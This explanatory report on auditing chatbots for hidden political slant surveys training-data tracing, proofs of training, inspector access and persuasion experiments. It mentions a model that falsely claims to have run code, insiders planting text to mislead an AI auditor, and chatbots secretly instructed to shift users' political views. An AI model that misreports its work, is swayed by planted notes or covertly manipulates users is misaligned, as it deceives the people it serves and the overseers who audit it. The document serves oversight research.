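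The method also worked on an unmodified open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. $R$ was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0 for two others that an earlier search had not found in the model. In a test on seven AuditBench models, the examples only had to be on a related topic. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples were arguments for deploying AI quickly. The researchers had chosen those seven models because the models' behaviours were already fairly visible.

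To investigate our politician, an inspector could write answers that openly praise her and each of her rivals, train the model on each set, and see whose praise it learns fastest. The inspector would need a list of suspects but wouldn't need to know the trigger. A single run on the smallest models took 14 to 89 minutes on one advanced chip, so testing 200 suspects might take a few hundred chip-hours, and far more on a frontier model. But a model might learn to praise her faster because she is famous. Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how often the method raises false alarms or misses real behaviours. The method also doesn't reveal the trigger, so the inspector would still need other evidence to show what the model does in practice.

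### What fully open models allow

A few developers publish everything an inspector would ask for. The best known is Ai2, a nonprofit research institute that releases its Olmo models with their training data.

Ai2 also runs a tool that searches the data for the source of an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it does this for OLMo 2, whose data contain 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens:

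1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the data.
2. It keeps the passages least likely to occur by chance, about 23 for an answer of 460 tokens.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each passage.
4. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the conversation.

Ai2's tool takes about 4.5 seconds per answer because Ai2 has sorted the data in advance, so the tool can look up a passage the way a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. The index needs one ordinary server and 40 terabytes of fast storage. Any developer could build the same tool for its own data and let inspectors use it without publishing anything.

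A match proves that the passage was in the training data, which outsiders can rarely establish for a closed model. It doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, hundreds of pages may contain the same fact, and removing any one of them probably wouldn't change the answer. The tool also misses influence that doesn't depend on exact wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code was often enough to hide its source, because every new name breaks the match. A chatbot might likewise learn warmth from the 3,000 conversations without repeating a sentence from them.

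To prove cause, someone has to compare models trained with and without the suspect documents. If $D$ is the full dataset and $S$ the suspect part, the effect on the model's warmth towards the politician is

$$\text{average warmth after training on } D \;-\; \text{average warmth after training on } D \text{ without } S.$$

The averages are over several training runs because repeated runs differ slightly. For documents in the pretraining corpus, this would mean repeating pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage, several times. Repeating post-training is much more practical, since it accounts for 1.6 billion of OLMo 2's tokens, or about 0.03%. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model has to write many answers during training, but an outside laboratory could still afford to repeat the earlier steps on a model of this size.

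Attribution methods are meant to estimate the same effect without retraining. *TRAK* (2023), for example, tests whether such a method can find the documents from which a language model learned a particular fact during fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions, an older family of these methods, too computationally demanding to use on trillions of tokens.

Even a fully open corpus is too large for anyone to read. A person who looked at one of OLMo 2's documents every second, without a break, would need about a century. A language model could read the whole corpus, but if it wrongly flagged one document in a million, inspectors would have to check more than 3,000 false alarms. The post-training data contain only 1.7 million documents, so an inspector with limited time should probably start there.

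### Is this the data the company used?

An employee who added the 3,000 conversations could leave them out of the copy that the inspector sees. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a defence in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which they call a proof of training data. In outline:

1. The developer saves the model at regular intervals during training. It gives the inspector hashes of the saved versions, the code and the data, in the order in which the model trained on them.
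2. It also commits to its random choices in advance, so that it can't later search for choices that make a false record fit.
3. The inspector picks some intervals, repeats the training from one saved version to the next, and checks that the result is close to the version on record. Short repeats stay close even though two complete runs would drift apart.
4. The inspector checks whether the model became unusually good at predicting each listed text just after it supposedly trained on it, because models briefly overfit to what they have just seen.

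Repeating 10 of 1,000 equal intervals takes about 1% of the computation used in the original training. But if the conversations went into a single interval, the inspector has only a 1% chance of picking it. The fourth step takes much less computation, but it can only test texts on the list, so it can't reveal one that the developer left off. It makes sense to repeat all of the last, small stages of fine-tuning, where an insider would most want to add data. The researchers tested their methods on language models far smaller than today's chatbots.

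Cryptography could in principle let an inspector verify training without repeating any of it or seeing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues had a computer generate a mathematical proof that it carried out each training step correctly on data it had committed to. An inspector can check such a proof in a fraction of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes per step for an image model with 10 million weights. A 70-billion-weight language model is 7,000 times as large.

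Signed records require far fewer resources. They supplement the logs and hashes that Banerjee and Aarne recommend with the digital signature of whoever made each change and a copy kept by an outside party, so that nobody can alter an entry unnoticed. The signature doesn't show that the entry was true when signed, or that nobody also trained the model on other files.

Secure hardware could close part of that gap. Some recent processors and AI chips contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can run a program in protected memory. The chip would hash the training code and data as it loaded them, hash the final weights, and sign a statement that the code and data produced those weights. The inspector would check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and check that the hashes match the files.

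No public account appears to describe anyone doing this for a frontier training run, which involves thousands of chips. The protection is also weakest against whoever owns the machines. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract such keys using less than $1,000 of equipment.

### Who controls the inspector's tools

Most outside evaluators still have only query access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines two arrangements that could make companies more willing to offer greater access. A clean room is an isolated environment for examining sensitive material, and a clean team sees confidential information but takes no part in its organisation's competitive decisions.

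In a company-run clean room, the inspector still depends on the company's staff to load the right weights and build the search index. An insider could load a clean copy of the model, leave a folder out of the index, or plant text in the data to mislead an AI auditor, such as a note stating that an expert has already approved the dataset. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own agent and failed, but they expect a more skilled attacker might succeed.

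Inspectors can reduce these risks by bringing their own software and choosing without warning which files to open. They can also check whether the weights match those behind the public service, using a test by Gao and colleagues that outsiders can't run on a closed model. An inspector in the building could generate answers from the weights on the company's servers, collect answers from the public chatbot through an ordinary customer's account, and run the test on the two sets. The inspector would have to include the company's system prompt and search results when generating the first set, or the test would detect their effects instead of a difference in weights.

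## How much a slanted chatbot changes opinions

Even if an inspector proved that the developer had used the 3,000 conversations, voters would still want to know whether the chatbot's extra warmth towards the politician changed anyone's mind. The largest persuasion experiments don't quite test this, because their chatbots openly argued for one side. A few smaller experiments are closer to the politician's case, because the researchers didn't tell participants about the chatbot's slant.

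### Chatbots that argue for a position

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with 19 language models, each instructed to argue for a particular stance. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. On average, the models moved opinions by 9.4 points in about nine minutes.

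The table shows how much several changes added to that effect.

| What the researchers compared | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 points |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, with different post-training | 3.5 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |

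The GPT-4o comparison is the most relevant to undisclosed influence. OpenAI's March 2025 version was more persuasive than its August 2024 version, by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Nothing suggests that OpenAI was trying to make it more persuasive. But a developer can evidently change how persuasive its chatbot is during a stage of training that outsiders can't see.

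The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had the chatbot write at least 12 replies each time and send the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no clear effect. The 3,000 conversations might likewise change which politician a chatbot favours without making it more persuasive.

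Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under instructions to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A slanted chatbot may therefore be able to persuade users without lying, by giving them many true facts that all favour one side.

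Another experiment, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues in *Nature* (2025), tested whether a chatbot could change people's opinions of candidates. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. The pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters by 1.5 points according to the same site, and by more than two according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points.

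David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect". Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the results may not apply to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). They apply even less directly to a chatbot that users believe is impartial. Such users might be less on their guard, but the chatbot would also have to argue less openly.

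Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They matched 6,923 people with an AI or a human without telling them which. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. It also persuaded people to donate more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

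The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. This again suggests that it persuaded people by giving them more information. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. The researchers point out that if rival campaigns all used the same few models, the companies that built them could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

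### When nobody announces the slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hidden instructions made it liberal, conservative or neutral, and the researchers did not mention bias to the participants. In one task, people used the chatbot to learn about little-known political topics. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four public services and got the chatbot's comments on their budget.

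In the budget task, both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the chatbot's side. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

The slant came mainly from what the chatbots emphasised. All three used much the same persuasion techniques, but the conservative chatbot talked more about safety and the liberal one more about fairness and equality.

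In the other task, the liberal chatbot moved opinions on traditionally liberal topics, such as multifamily housing, no further than the neutral one did. The neutral chatbot had already made participants from both parties more favourable to those topics. A chatbot can therefore change people's opinions even if no one has instructed it to take a side.

Of the people who used a slanted chatbot, 54% noticed the slant, and it appeared to influence them about as much as those who didn't notice. Fisher and colleagues warn that their sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. People who said they knew more than most about AI were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons. The instructions told the chatbot which side to take on each topic, so the slant was probably much stronger than a slightly warmer tone towards a politician. A weaker slant should be harder to notice but would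 presumably also have less effect.

Writing assistants can also influence people by suggesting words that users adopt as their own. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had more than 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely as those without an assistant to write a paragraph agreeing with that side. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) reports that the assistant also changed the opinions people gave in a later survey. The assistant influenced even those who spent five minutes writing, so people were not just accepting its suggestions to save time.

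In a later pair of experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as the death penalty and whether felons should be allowed to vote, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) report that opinions moved towards the assistant's position and that most participants were unaware of its bias (*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*). Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even for people who didn't accept the suggestions. That is equivalent to about 12 points on a 100-point scale, which would be as large as many of the effects of open argument. But the figure comes from a news digest, and 5-point and 100-point scales aren't strictly comparable.

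Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote, and telling others afterwards, did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments for the same position did, perhaps because people partly persuade themselves when they write an opinion down. That explanation applies to someone drafting a post about the politician's tax cut with a chatbot's help, but less to someone who only asks what the tax cut did.

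These results are discouraging for general disclaimers, such as a notice that a chatbot may be biased. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that labelling a message as AI-written hasn't reduced its persuasive effect either. Disclosure could still help in other ways. A user who learned that the developer had secretly trained its chatbot to favour the politician could switch to another chatbot, whereas people in an experiment have to use the one they are given.

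### Why the effect on an election could be small

The effects of these conversations fade. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up to the 2026 comparison that September, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. The follow-up was not preregistered, but it covered 2,782 people. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects, so their experiment can't show whether the effect of a hidden slant fades as quickly.

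Experiments also pay people to have conversations they might never choose to have. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-filled discussions that persuade people most are perhaps the least likely to happen outside a survey. In a real campaign, people would also hear from the politician's rivals, journalists and their own friends.

Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes a message much more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive or personally tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the *Science* experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Both studies found that tailoring a message to the individual adds little or nothing, so a developer's knowledge of its users may be less dangerous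 than people often assume.

Relatively few people use chatbots for politics. Pew reported in October 2026 that 8% of Americans used them for information about elections. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 voters surveyed in May 2026 planned to get political information from chatbots. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics and that 63% would be uncomfortable using one to choose a candidate. The surveys used different questions, so the differences between their results don't show a trend.

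### Everyday questions and scale

Many more people use chatbots for purposes other than elections. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, about a quarter use them daily, and roughly four in ten use them to search for information. Someone who asks why the local hospital is short of money may get an answer that blames or excuses a politician, but probably wouldn't tell a pollster that they had used a chatbot for an election. In Fisher and colleagues' first task, 81% of opening questions asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the chatbot's opinion.

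People may also have little reason to doubt such answers. In a separate Pew Research Center survey (2026), nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health information found it at least somewhat helpful. They might not trust the same chatbot about politics, but they are already used to relying on its answers.

Kuenzler argues in Salon that small differences in framing can add up to significant distortions when a few developers dominate the market. Mor Naaman, a researcher on the writing experiments, warns in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that one biased model with many users could sway a whole population. Neither has measured such an effect. The effect depends partly on how people respond to consulting the same chatbot every day, since repeated exposure might renew a change in opinion that would otherwise fade. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as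 a question for future research.

### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation shows how far the conclusion depends on the assumptions. Let $r$ be the share of voters who look for information with the slanted chatbot, $q$ the share of those who ask it something relevant to the politician before the election, and $d$ the average change in their rating of her on a 100-point scale. The average change across all voters is then

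$$r\times q\times d.$$

The values below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of any real chatbot's influence.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who use the chatbot for information ($r$) | 4% | 30% |
| Users who ask a relevant question ($q$) | 25% | 75% |
| Change in their rating of her ($d$) | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| **Average change across all voters** | **0.005 points** | **0.9 points** |

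The low value of $r$ applies if the slanted chatbot serves half of the 8% in Pew's October survey, and the high value applies if it serves three-quarters of the four in ten adults who search for information with chatbots. The high value of $d$ is roughly the pro-Harris chatbot's effect immediately after a conversation. The low value is what would be left if about 14% of that effect remained, as in the follow-up to the 2026 comparison.

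Suppose a million people vote, and each point on the scale makes one voter in a hundred switch from a rival to the politician, though nobody has established this rate. The slant would then win her 50 votes in the low case and 9,000 in the high case. Each switch also takes a vote from her rival, so the margin would change by 100 or 18,000 votes. A change of 100 would almost never decide an election of that size, but a change of 18,000 would reverse any defeat by less than 1.8 percentage points.

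The high result is 180 times the low one. The assumptions about the chatbot's reach and its effect on each person contribute about equally to this gap. Surveys could fairly easily narrow the range for reach. The effect on each person is harder to pin down, because both values of $d$ come from chatbots that argued openly for a candidate. A chatbot that was only slightly warmer towards the politician might have less effect than the low value assumes, though daily use could make its effect larger.
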